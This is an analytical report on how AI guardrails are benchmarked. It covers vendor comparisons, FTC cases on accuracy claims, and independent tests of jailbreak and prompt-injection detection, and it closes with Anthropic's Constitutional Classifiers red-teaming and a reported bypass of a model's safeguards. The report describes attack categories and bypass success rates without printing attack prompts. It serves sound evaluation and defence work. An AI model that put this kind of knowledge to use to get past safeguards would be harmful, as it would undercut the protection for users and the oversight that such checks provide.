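| Azure Content Safety | 715 | 83.9% | 24 | 14.5% |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but its lead over the runner-up was ten prompts on one and a single prompt on the other. With margins this small, the labels alone could decide the ranking. DKnownAI Guard must have blocked at least ten prompts that the annotators called harmful and Lakera let through. If the annotators had called those ten harmless, the two products would have tied on detection, and Lakera would have had the lower false-positive rate, at 12 percent to DKnownAI's 15. All 1,018 prompts were labelled harmful in the original datasets,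 so the seller's team had changed 166 labels, and a different team would surely have changed a somewhat different set.

Li and colleagues also decided what counted as a block by each rival. Lakera gives each detection a confidence level, and they counted only the two highest. Including lower levels could only have raised Lakera's detection rate, possibly past DKnownAI's, but it might also have raised its false-positive rate. For Azure, they counted any sign of harm, however mild, which probably raised its false-positive rate. Azure still detected the fewest harmful prompts, so this threshold does not explain its low detection rate.

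The choice of prompts may also have helped. One of the eight datasets, CSSBench, consists of attack patterns specific to Chinese, which a product from Beijing might well handle better than American products do. Li and colleagues do not say how many prompts came from each dataset, or whether they used any of the datasets to develop their own product.

Finally, the test contained no ordinary prompts. All 166 harmless prompts came from collections of attacks and look suspicious, as the researchers acknowledge when they explain the high false-positive rates. A bank choosing a guardrail for its customer service chatbot would learn little from this test about how often the product blocks a customer asking about a lost card.

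Despite these problems, the report is more useful than a bare percentage. Li and colleagues give the date, datasets, false-positive rates, raw counts and rules for counting a block. Without those details, nobody outside the company could see how fragile the first-place ranking is. The large gaps between DKnownAI Guard and the AWS and Azure products are unlikely to be due to chance, though the choice of prompts and settings may explain part of them.

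The AI Guardrails Index, another seller-written comparison, is broader. Guardrails AI, which makes guardrails and distributes other developers' products, published it in February 2025. The index compares 24 guardrails in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and hallucinations (false statements that a model invents), and measures the delay each one adds. Covering so many products makes it harder to tailor the test against any one rival. But Guardrails AI still chose the categories, test items and settings, so a buyer should want someone else to repeat the results.

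### IBM and a benchmark it did not write

IBM had stronger support for its claims about its Granite Guardian models. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM therefore did not choose the items, write the labels or decide how to treat its competitors. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that its models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85 or 86 percent, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76 and 82 percent.

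IBM does not say in the announcement whether the 86 percent is a detection rate, the share of items sorted correctly or some combined score, and it gives no false-positive rate. A deployer who reads the figure as "catches 86 percent of harmful prompts" may be wrong. The page is undated but appears to be from 2025, and newer models may have changed the ranking since.

Even an outside benchmark may include questions that a developer used to train or tune its product. Only five of the 40 datasets were new, so developers may have used some of the others. One of IBM's researchers said that the models did well on benchmarks the team had not tested them on, which is somewhat reassuring. IBM also reports that Granite Guardian did well in languages other than English, although IBM had trained it only on English data. Familiarity with the test items is a less likely explanation for that result, unless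 the items were translations of well-known English ones.

Companies also choose which results to publicise. IBM had good reason to announce a first place, and a company that finished fifteenth would probably not have announced its result. Buyers who learn about benchmarks from vendors' announcements will mostly hear about the ones each vendor won, so they need to look at the full ranking.

### The American rule on advertising claims

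The FTC enforces a law against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it set out in the 1980s, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. A company that had no evidence when it made a claim can therefore break the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. "Detects 98 percent of attacks" is an objective claim because someone could measure it, while "peace of mind for parents" is probably too vague.

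How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If it advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of gathering evidence and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. By this standard, a promise to protect children from predators should need stronger evidence than a promise to load pages faster. Companies must also support the claims their advertisements imply. A vendor that never says "your child will be safe" may still need evidence for that claim if reasonable parents would infer it from the advertisement.

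The case most like a guardrail accuracy claim concerned Workado, which sold a tool for recognising AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, where random guessing would score about 50 percent. According to the FTC, this was because the model had been trained to classify academic writing, while Workado sold it for a much wider range of material. Guardrail vendors can easily make the same mistake, for instance by testing on famous English jailbreaks and selling to a company whose customers write in Polish. That August the FTC finalised an order forbidding Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

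Evolv sold scanners to schools, promising that AI would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC said the scanners had missed weapons while flagging items such as laptops and water bottles. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. In 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through one of the scanners. The school then made the system more sensitive, and half of its alarms were reportedly false. Web filters and guardrails face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, and a claim about detection alone leaves out the false alarms.

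In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, lacked evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The number of attack examples that a guardrail vendor advertises could mislead buyers in the same way if most of the examples are rewordings of a few originals.

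None of those three companies sold a parental control or an AI guardrail. NGL Labs, which came closer, ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and said that its AI moderation filtered out bullying and other harmful messages. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney called this false, and in July 2024 the company agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to anyone under 18. NGL's filter was built into its app, like Meta's protections, so parents and teenagers relied on it without buying it separately.

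An earlier FTC case involved a parental control vendor, but it concerned privacy, not whether the software protected children. In 2010 EchoMetrix, the maker of Sentry Parental Controls, settled charges that it had not properly told parents it would share information about their children's online activity with marketers. The deception allegations in the states' 2026 case against Meta concerned the harm its platforms did to young people, not the accuracy of its supervision tools.

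All of these companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. The cases are also few compared with the number of products on sale, since Mindgard counts hundreds of guardrails alone. The FTC does not approve advertisements in advance, so a percentage on a vendor's website may not have passed any official check.

### Why vendors give a bare number

Vendors have some reasonable excuses. Buyers ask for a number, often because they have to compare several products and justify their choice to a manager. A vendor that answers "87 percent on difficult attacks, with 2 percent false positives" may lose the sale to one that says "98 percent", even if the first product is better. No single vendor can fix this by being more careful.

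Vendors also have a good reason to keep their test items secret. Once the items are public, attackers can study what the filter catches, and developers can train their products on the items, after which a high score means little. Mindgard similarly suspects that vendors make sure to do well on well-known independent benchmarks, even when they have not trained on them directly.

A vendor can keep the test items secret and still say how many there were, what kinds of harm and languages they covered, who labelled them, which settings it used, when it ran the test and how many harmless items the filter blocked. AV-Comparatives, for example, publishes the size of its test and its pass marks. The number of items matters because a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If a filter catches 97 of 100 randomly sampled attacks, the vendor can advertise a rate of 97 percent, but the true rate could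 plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent.

Guardrail vendors can also fairly say that they don't control the result, because the deployer chooses the settings, sees the conversations and decides what happens after a block. The vendor therefore often can't measure whether the chatbot's users are safer. That is a good reason to claim only test accuracy, but it doesn't excuse advertising safety based on an accuracy test.

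## What independent tests of AI guardrails have found

In the broadest independent test of AI guardrails, the best products caught more than nine in ten plainly harmful requests and hardly ever flagged a harmless one. Products did worse on disguised requests, mainly because many filters also flagged harmless prompts written in a similar form. Some of the same products scored much lower in other tests, largely because those tests covered different harms. All of these tests measure accuracy on prepared examples, so they don't show whether guardrails protect anyone.

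### How BELLS-O tests a filter

In the broadest test, BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised guardrails and general models. The test excludes filters that AI companies build into their own chatbots, because a deployer cannot buy them separately. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

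To test prompt filtering, the researchers assembled 1,100 harmful prompts (100 for each of 11 kinds of harm) and 300 harmless ones. They wrote 300 of the harmful prompts by hand, borrowed 420 from existing safety datasets and had an uncensored AI model generate the other 380. Mixing sources reduces the advantage of a filter that happens to suit one author's style. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and they left out borderline ones.

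A second dataset, used to test the filtering of answers, contains 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, all written by the same uncensored model. One researcher checked a fifth of the harmful ones. To test guardrails against jailbreaks, the researchers combined two datasets of their own with two public ones, for a total of 19,049 prompts. About a tenth of these are harmless requests, most of which the researchers had disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones.

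Waibl and colleagues measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. They ran the moderation tests five times, with almost identical results, and the jailbreak tests once.

### Plain requests and answers

The table shows the leading systems in plain content moderation, along with some others:

| System | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers detected | Harmless answers flagged |
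|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (specialised) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
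| ShieldGemma 2B (specialised) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The leading systems detected 93 to 96 percent of harmful items, and most of them flagged very few harmless ones. The differences in detection between the specialised and general systems in this group were not statistically significant. IBM had advertised Granite Guardian's benchmark ranking, and the model also did well here, detecting 93.1 percent of harmful prompts and flagging 0.3 percent of harmless ones.

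A filter that flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3 percent, or 13 refusals per thousand harmless questions. The prompts were also easy to recognize as harmless. A nurse's question about overdoses would be harder to classify, and Waibl and colleagues expect that borderline prompts would raise every system's false-positive rate.

The leading guardrails differ more in speed and cost than in accuracy. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was about as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but took 0.13 seconds to check an answer, compared with 1.12 seconds for GPT-5.2. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, checking them all would cost $86 a day with Qwen3Guard and $950 with GPT-5.2.

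Detection of harmful prompts varied widely by kind of harm. The average across all the systems ranged from 66 percent for cheating, plagiarism and spam to 91 percent for harm to minors. The average for self-harm was 78 percent, but individual systems varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged only 38 percent of the self-harm prompts but 89 percent of the harmful answers to such prompts. Perhaps the model tends to respond to a prompt from a person in distress as a request for help, and flags the danger once an answer gives a lethal dose. A deployer using it as a filter would benefit from checking answers as well as prompts.

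### Disguised requests

Jailbreak detection produced the most striking result in BELLS-O. These are the average rates for some of the 19 systems that took this test:

| System | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% |
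| Mistral Large 3 (general) | 68.2% | 6.1% |

The first column alone is a poor basis for choosing a filter, because one that flagged everything would score 100 percent. Lakera Guard has the highest score in that column, but it flagged disguised harmful prompts only about 1.2 times as often as disguised harmless ones, so its flags did little to separate the two. GPT-5.2 missed about twice as many of the harmful prompts as Lakera Guard did, but it flagged harmful prompts nearly six times as often as harmless ones.

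The 81.9 percent figure depends on how Waibl and colleagues labelled the requests. They wanted to test whether filters detect harmful intent, so they labelled harmless requests as harmless even when they were written as jailbreaks. A bank might prefer to label such requests as attacks, because its customers have no reason to disguise a question about a lost card, and anyone who does may be probing the chatbot's defences. Most of Lakera Guard's false positives would then count as correct detections. The developer of a general-purpose assistant, whose users write fiction and paste in unusual text, would probably prefer the researchers' rule.

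The figure is also an average of three datasets, in which Lakera Guard flagged 54, 96 and 96 percent of the harmless prompts. One of the two datasets with 96 percent consists of 836 variations on a single harmless sentence, so it shows little about how the product treats other harmless requests. Without that dataset, the average would be about 75 percent, which is still very high. Labelling cannot explain why Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the undisguised harmless prompts in the moderation test.

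The other specialised jailbreak detectors had the same problem to a lesser degree. All five flagged more than a quarter of the disguised harmless prompts on average. The researchers suspect that such detectors react to the form of an attack, while general models are better at interpreting the underlying request. But general models are slower, and the leading commercial ones cost far more per check.

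Seventeen of the 19 systems detected fewer than half of the harmful prompts that used one of the techniques, and the median detection rate was 12 percent. The other two systems detected at least half, but they also flagged most of the harmless prompts that used the same technique.

Specialised products were better than general models at detecting prompt injection (planted instructions). PIGuard detected 92.1 percent of these attacks and flagged only 0.3 percent of harmless texts, while the best general model detected 69.2 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers asked the general models whether a text was harmful, and many planted instructions are harmless in themselves. On one of the two datasets, the best general model came within three points of PIGuard. When used to detect jailbreaks, however, PIGuard flagged more than half of the disguised harmless prompts.

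Newer and larger general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms, without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 percent of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 26 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The two detected almost the same share of harmful prompts. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, so later models may do better.

### Test items that favour a related model

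In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97 percent of the harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. This was suspicious because Ministral 3B is a small model from Mistral, and an uncensored version of a larger Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts. Language models leave statistical patterns in their text, and a model from the same family may be unusually good at recognising them.

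Waibl and colleagues therefore used an unrelated model to paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts and left the other harmful prompts unchanged. Ministral 3B's score fell by three percentage points, to about 94 percent, while no other system's score changed much. Three points of 1,100 prompts is about 33 prompts, all of which must have been among the 380 paraphrased ones, so its detection rate on those fell by nearly nine points.

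A buyer could not have seen this advantage in the final score. The researchers looked for it because the winner was implausible, and they might have accepted the same result from a large, well-known model. Benchmarks increasingly use AI-written items because having people write them is slow and expensive, so the same bias could easily affect other rankings.

BELLS-O may still contain a weaker bias of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the systems tested, helped select the synthetic prompts. It detected 77 percent of them but 58 percent of the other prompts. The gap was 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about five points or less for most systems. Haiku may have selected prompts that Claude models detect more easily, although OpenAI's moderation filter, which played no part in the selection, had a gap of 10 points.

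The prompts borrowed from public datasets may also have inflated the systems' scores. All 24 systems in the prompt test detected a smaller share of the handwritten prompts than of the borrowed ones, though for one the difference was tiny. Llama Guard 4 detected 52 percent of the handwritten prompts and 81 percent of the borrowed ones. Its developers may have trained it on those datasets or on similar material, or the handwritten prompts may be subtler. Either way, a vendor's score on public datasets probably overstates how well the product would do on new prompts.

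### Harms outside a filter's coverage

Developers decide which harms their guardrails should recognise, and a test may include others. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran four specialised guardrails on about 1,200 items from six public datasets, half of them harmful:

| Guardrail | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
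| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |

Google's ShieldGemma has a policy that covers only four kinds of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a dataset with 14 kinds. It might still satisfy a deployer worried only about those four. WildGuard and Aegis missed fewer, but each had training data that overlapped with one of the six test datasets, which may have helped them.

Hu also tested six general models, all much smaller than GPT-5.2. Llama 3.1 flagged 85 percent of harmless items, while OLMo 2 missed 54 percent of harmful ones. Each model had to answer A for "flag" or B for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, the model's main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 comparisons. Anyone who prompts a small general model to act as a filter therefore needs to test the exact prompt they will use.

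*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the widest differences between subjects. It tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, such as finance, education and cybersecurity. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policies, including company rules and laws. They then used uncensored models to write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it. Llama Guard 4 detected 76 percent of the harmful cybersecurity items and 61 percent of those in finance, but only 3 percent of those based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Meta presumably never designed it to judge whether a company handles personal data lawfully. The detection rate of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails ranged from 27 percent on the EU's AI law to 80 percent on cybersecurity.

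A newer version is not always better. Llama Guard 2 detected 60 percent of the GDPR violations, while version 4 missed almost all of them. Version 2 also detected 87 percent of the harmful items about legal practice, compared with 66 percent for version 4, but that lead is misleading. The published scores imply that only about half of what version 2 flagged in that domain was harmful. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as the researchers intended, version 2 flagged nearly everything. On the GDPR items, about 70 percent of what it flagged was harmful, so it does seem to have been the better filter there.

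Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, so this test is less independent than BELLS-O. But none of the 19 guardrails is a Virtue AI product, and the large differences between domains do not obviously serve the company's interests.

### Why one product gets such different scores

Results for the same guardrail can vary widely between tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, compares 14 guardrails on 79,331 items from four public datasets. The best, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, detected 84 percent of harmful items. Some larger guardrails missed up to 75 percent, and the paper names OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as an example of such cautious flagging. In BELLS-O, the same guardrail detected about 89 percent of harmful prompts.

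The tables below the headline scores would show a buyer much the same problem for other products. These are the shares of harmful items that four guardrails detected in three tests:

| Guardrail | BELLS-O, plain prompts | Safety-Flag | Poly-Guard, weakest to strongest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 89.1% | 50–90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | not tested | 3–76% |
| Azure Content Safety | 52.9% | not tested | 0–13% |
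| ShieldGemma 9B | not tested | 49.8% | 1–52% |

Coverage explains much of this. In BELLS-O, Microsoft's Azure filter caught about 90 percent of the hate speech, self-harm and sexual prompts but only 7 percent of those about cyberattacks. The ICLR comparison counts profanity as a harm, which BELLS-O does not, so a guardrail that ignores swearing would lose points only in the ICLR comparison. Web filter tests have the same problem.

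False-positive rates depend just as much on the choice of harmless items. WildGuard flagged 0.3 percent of the harmless prompts in BELLS-O but 13.1 percent of the harmless items in Safety-Flag, some of which are innocent questions that sound dangerous. Results for the Qwen3Guard family also vary with the test items in two developers' tests of their own products. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) says that the best Qwen3Guard versions flagged almost none of the answers to mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions. A vendor can therefore get a false-positive rate near zero by testing on school mathematics. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its own guardrails blocked about 4 to 5 percent of harmless queries from real users and that two Qwen3Guard versions blocked more.

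Labelling can have an even larger effect. Lakera Guard detected 95.3 percent of harmful prompts in both BELLS-O's jailbreak test and the seller-written comparison from Beijing, but its false-positive rate was 81.9 percent in the first and 12.7 percent in the second. The two teams used different prompts and thresholds, and they probably also differed on whether to label suspicious-looking but harmless prompts as threats.

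Scores can also change when the test items stay almost the same. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with those from a run about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's detection of harmful answers had risen by 8 points and its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16 to 20 percent, most likely because the vendor had updated the product. GPT-5.2's detection of harmful prompts had fallen by 4 points, and the researchers could not identify why, since they had requested the same version of the model. Another guardrail, ThinkGuard, gained 9 points, mainly because the researchers had changed how their software interpreted its replies.

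Testers must also decide how to score prompts on which a filter gives no verdict. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave none for a fifth of BELLS-O's prompts, mostly because it refused to respond. Waibl and colleagues left those prompts out of its score. Counting the refusals as blocks would have raised its detection rate and counting them as misses would have lowered it, but neither rate would help a deployer whose filter gave no verdict on a fifth of messages.

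### Text about identity groups

An average false-positive rate can conceal a filter that makes more mistakes about some people than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined this with sentences from a large collection of web pages. They ran three guardrails on the sentences and compared how often each flagged those that mentioned different groups:

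| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The differences are large and point the same way in all three products, which come from developers on three continents. But the table does not show that the guardrails reacted to the identities themselves, and they may have been reacting mainly to sexual content. Every sentence tested had already been flagged by at least one of four older filters, so even the lowest rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, had flagged 99 percent of the sentences mentioning Central America, compared with 46 percent for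 Western Europe, and 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49 percent for cisgender people.

Flagging harmless content would still matter to the groups concerned, so Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. Qwen3Guard marked one sentence, about examining warts, as controversial, but a student wanted to keep it as health information.

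The 91.3 percent figure does not estimate how often guardrails are wrong in general, because the researchers favored sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should accept or produce the text. Two students also cannot represent the groups in question, and they disagreed with each other on about one sentence in seven.

A cleaner test would put different identities into otherwise identical sentences, so that any difference in flagging must come from the identity. Hu did not do this either, but gives examples of mistakes to look for. Two of the general models flagged a person's harmless remark about coming out to their parents. OLMo 2, which rarely flags anything, let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A deployer that judged filters only by their false-positive rates might prefer OLMo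 2, which would leave disabled users exposed to such statements.

### Live traffic, long conversations and harm

BELLS-O and Safety-Flag use fixed prompts, most of them short and in English. The tests try each prompt once, while a real user can keep rephrasing. They therefore measure how often a filter stops a particular message, which may be much more often than it stops a determined person. *PGuard* used real traffic, but only for harmless messages and only to test its developers' own product.

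Long conversations are also poorly tested. Waibl and colleagues gave each filter one prompt or one answer at a time, and they did not test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with outside tools. Kang and colleagues included conversations in which an imaginary user gradually reveals a harmful purpose. Encouragingly, the guardrails were more reliable on these than on single requests, but AI models wrote the conversations. None of the tests followed a real person's conversations with a chatbot over months, where the danger may lie in a pattern that no single message reveals.

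The tests also leave out most of what happens between a harmful request and an injury. BELLS-O tests filters without a chatbot behind them, so a prompt the filter misses counts as a failure even if the chatbot would have refused it. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a filter gets full credit for blocking instructions that would not have worked. None of the tests compared people using a chatbot with a guardrail to people using the same chatbot without one.

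## Whether the comparison between the two markets holds

The record of web filters is a good reason to doubt that a high accuracy score shows that a guardrail makes people safer. It is a weaker reason to expect guardrails to fail, because guardrails avoid some of the problems parents have with filters at home. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also published tests in which its own guardrails greatly reduced the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

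### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Web filters scored well in accuracy tests, but nobody went on to demonstrate a substantial protective effect.
2. The causes of that gap are also present in the guardrail market.
3. A guardrail's accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that it reduces harm.

The conclusion is that nobody should count guardrails as proven safety measures until someone has measured their effects.

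The first premise is true as worded. Filters scored well mainly on pornography in English, and surveys of families found anything from a sizeable difference in American homes to none among British 14- and 15-year-olds. But those surveys could have missed a modest benefit, so the studies don't support the broader claim that "filters don't work".

The third step would be somewhat convincing even without the comparison, since a test on prepared prompts leaves out the people who send and receive real ones. The filter studies show that the gap between accuracy and protection occurs in practice. They are only one case, though, and accurate spam filters do spare people a lot of spam, because they check every message and hardly anyone goes looking for what they blocked. The strength of the argument therefore depends a lot on whether guardrails are more like web filters or spam filters.

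### Which causes carry over

The buyer of a web filter is not the person it protects, and the same is partly true of AI guardrails. If a retailer's chatbot insults a customer, the retailer suffers too, so it has a strong reason to buy a guardrail that prevents this. But if the chatbot helps someone poison a neighbour, the neighbour has never heard of the guardrail and had no say in choosing it. The buyer is then more distant from the person protected than in a family, where the parent knows and loves the child.

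Defenders of guardrails can reply that the buyers are professionals. A bank, unlike a parent, can test several products on its own customers' messages, have its security staff attack them and write a minimum standard into the contract. But a company will probably be most careful about harms that would cost it money, and even a careful company has trouble finding good information. Waibl and colleagues built their benchmark because they thought practitioners had no reliable basis for choosing among dozens of products.

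Failures are hard to see in both markets, but less so for guardrails. A deployer can have someone read a random sample of the conversations the guardrail let through, while no parent could sample everything a child sees online. But the harm may happen weeks later and far from the chatbot, where no log will record it.

Someone also has to be allowed to read the logs, and many large firms must follow rules about who may see legal or medical material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme in which customers keep the logs and their own staff review them. More than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank classed as globally systemically important. Such firms are the most likely to have trained reviewers, while a small company with a chatbot on its website may well have nobody reading its logs.

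The problem of settings left at their defaults partly carries over. A deployer can configure a guardrail badly, just as a parent can with parental controls, although there seems to be no good survey of how often this happens. Take-up is a much smaller problem for guardrails than for parental controls, because all the traffic to a product passes through the guardrail. One decision by the deployer therefore covers every user, whether or not they know the guardrail exists.

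This also makes mistakes easier to correct. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier that screens biology questions to Claude Fable 5, a model it had released in June, and no user had to change a setting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier diverts about 85 percent fewer questions to a weaker model.

Users can go elsewhere, and for most harmful content this is as much a problem for AI guardrails as for parental controls. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading AI systems, found that basic, widely available methods got past the safeguards of some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to get past others. Users can also download an open-weight model, run it themselves and switch off the guardrail.

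In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasonably argues that the bypass was therefore minor, but the same finding implies that blocking such requests in Fable 5 prevents very little harm. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

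The problem is less serious when only the most advanced models can do what the user wants. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, anyone it refuses would have to settle for worse help, at least until other developers catch up. People who aren't determined may not go elsewhere either. A distressed person whose chatbot declines to discuss methods of suicide won't necessarily open another.

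Finally, the comparison holds fully in that both parental controls and AI guardrails cover only some harms. Microsoft's Azure filter, for example, missed nearly all the requests about cyberattacks in the BELLS-O test. AISI found that companies had defended their systems much better against biological misuse than against other kinds, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests even when the user made no attempt to disguise them.

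The second premise is therefore partly true. It is most convincing for a determined person who wants something many models can provide, and least convincing for an ordinary user of one well-run product.

### One page or every step

Another difference favours guardrails. A teenager looking for pornography needs only one page that the filter misses, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct help with every difficult step, so each refusal could stop the project.

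In a simple model, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60 percent of the steps in a process and only partial information for the rest. If partial information were useless, the attacker would need a detailed answer for every step, and the chance of getting them all in a ten-step process would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. A guardrail that fails more often than it works could then still prevent nearly all such attempts.

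The researchers acknowledge that their calculation assumes the steps are independent, but the steps often won't be. Someone who finds a way past a guardrail for one question can usually try it on the next. An attacker may also be able to get a missing step from a textbook or another chatbot. Many harms require only a single answer, such as the lethal dose of a common medicine. The two markets do differ here, but mainly for long and technically difficult crimes.

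### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best counterexample to the argument is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a series of guardrails. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses a language model to generate thousands of examples from this list, then trains the classifiers on them. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

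Sharma and colleagues published tests of two versions in 2025, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later one:

| Version | Test | Harmful answers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Outside testers, over 3,000 hours | No submission answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | About 44% |
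| Improved version, 2025 | Prepared attempts, marked by AI | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Later version, 2026 | Human testers, about 1,700 hours | No method answered all eight questions in that much detail | 0.05% |

The fall from 86 to 4.4 percent is much better evidence than an ordinary accuracy score because the researchers compared the same chatbot with and without the guardrail and counted the harmful answers that reached the user. BELLS-O tests guardrails with no chatbot behind them. For parental controls, the closest equivalent to a comparison with and without the product seems to be the surveys of families, which relied on people's memories.

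The 2025 results are less impressive than they look because the two strongest figures come from different versions. People spent thousands of hours trying to break a prototype that was far too strict for everyday use. The researchers tested the improved, usable version only on prepared attempts to break it. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

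The 2026 version largely closes this gap. People tried to break it, and Cunningham and colleagues also ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records what it would have blocked without affecting users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the 2026 version's extra computation at about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the improved 2025 version.

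Some of the reported progress is uncertain, though. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, so by that comparison the drop was only about a third. The 0.05 percent figure also includes any requests the system was right to flag, and the month of live traffic doesn't show how many harmful requests it missed.

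The evidence that the new design is harder to break is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, and roughly 12 percent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between the two tests. The new design may well be stronger, but one weakness is too little data to measure the improvement.

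### A developer testing its own system

Anthropic employs all of the researchers on the 2026 paper and nearly all of those on the 2025 paper. The company wrote the rules, chose the questions, decided how much detail made an answer harmful and built the system that marked the answers. It also decides which results to publish. A buyer should treat the exact percentages with the same caution as any other seller's.

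But Anthropic's tests have strengths that vendors' comparisons usually lack. For the tests of the prototype, it invited 405 outsiders to break the system and rewarded them for finding failures, with up to $15,000 for a method that worked across all the questions. The papers also report results that a salesperson would leave out, such as the 44 percent refusal rate. Another was an installation error that let users receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. Anthropic has since said that testers found one method that worked on all the questions against the first generation, presumably in a later round, because the 2025 paper reports none.

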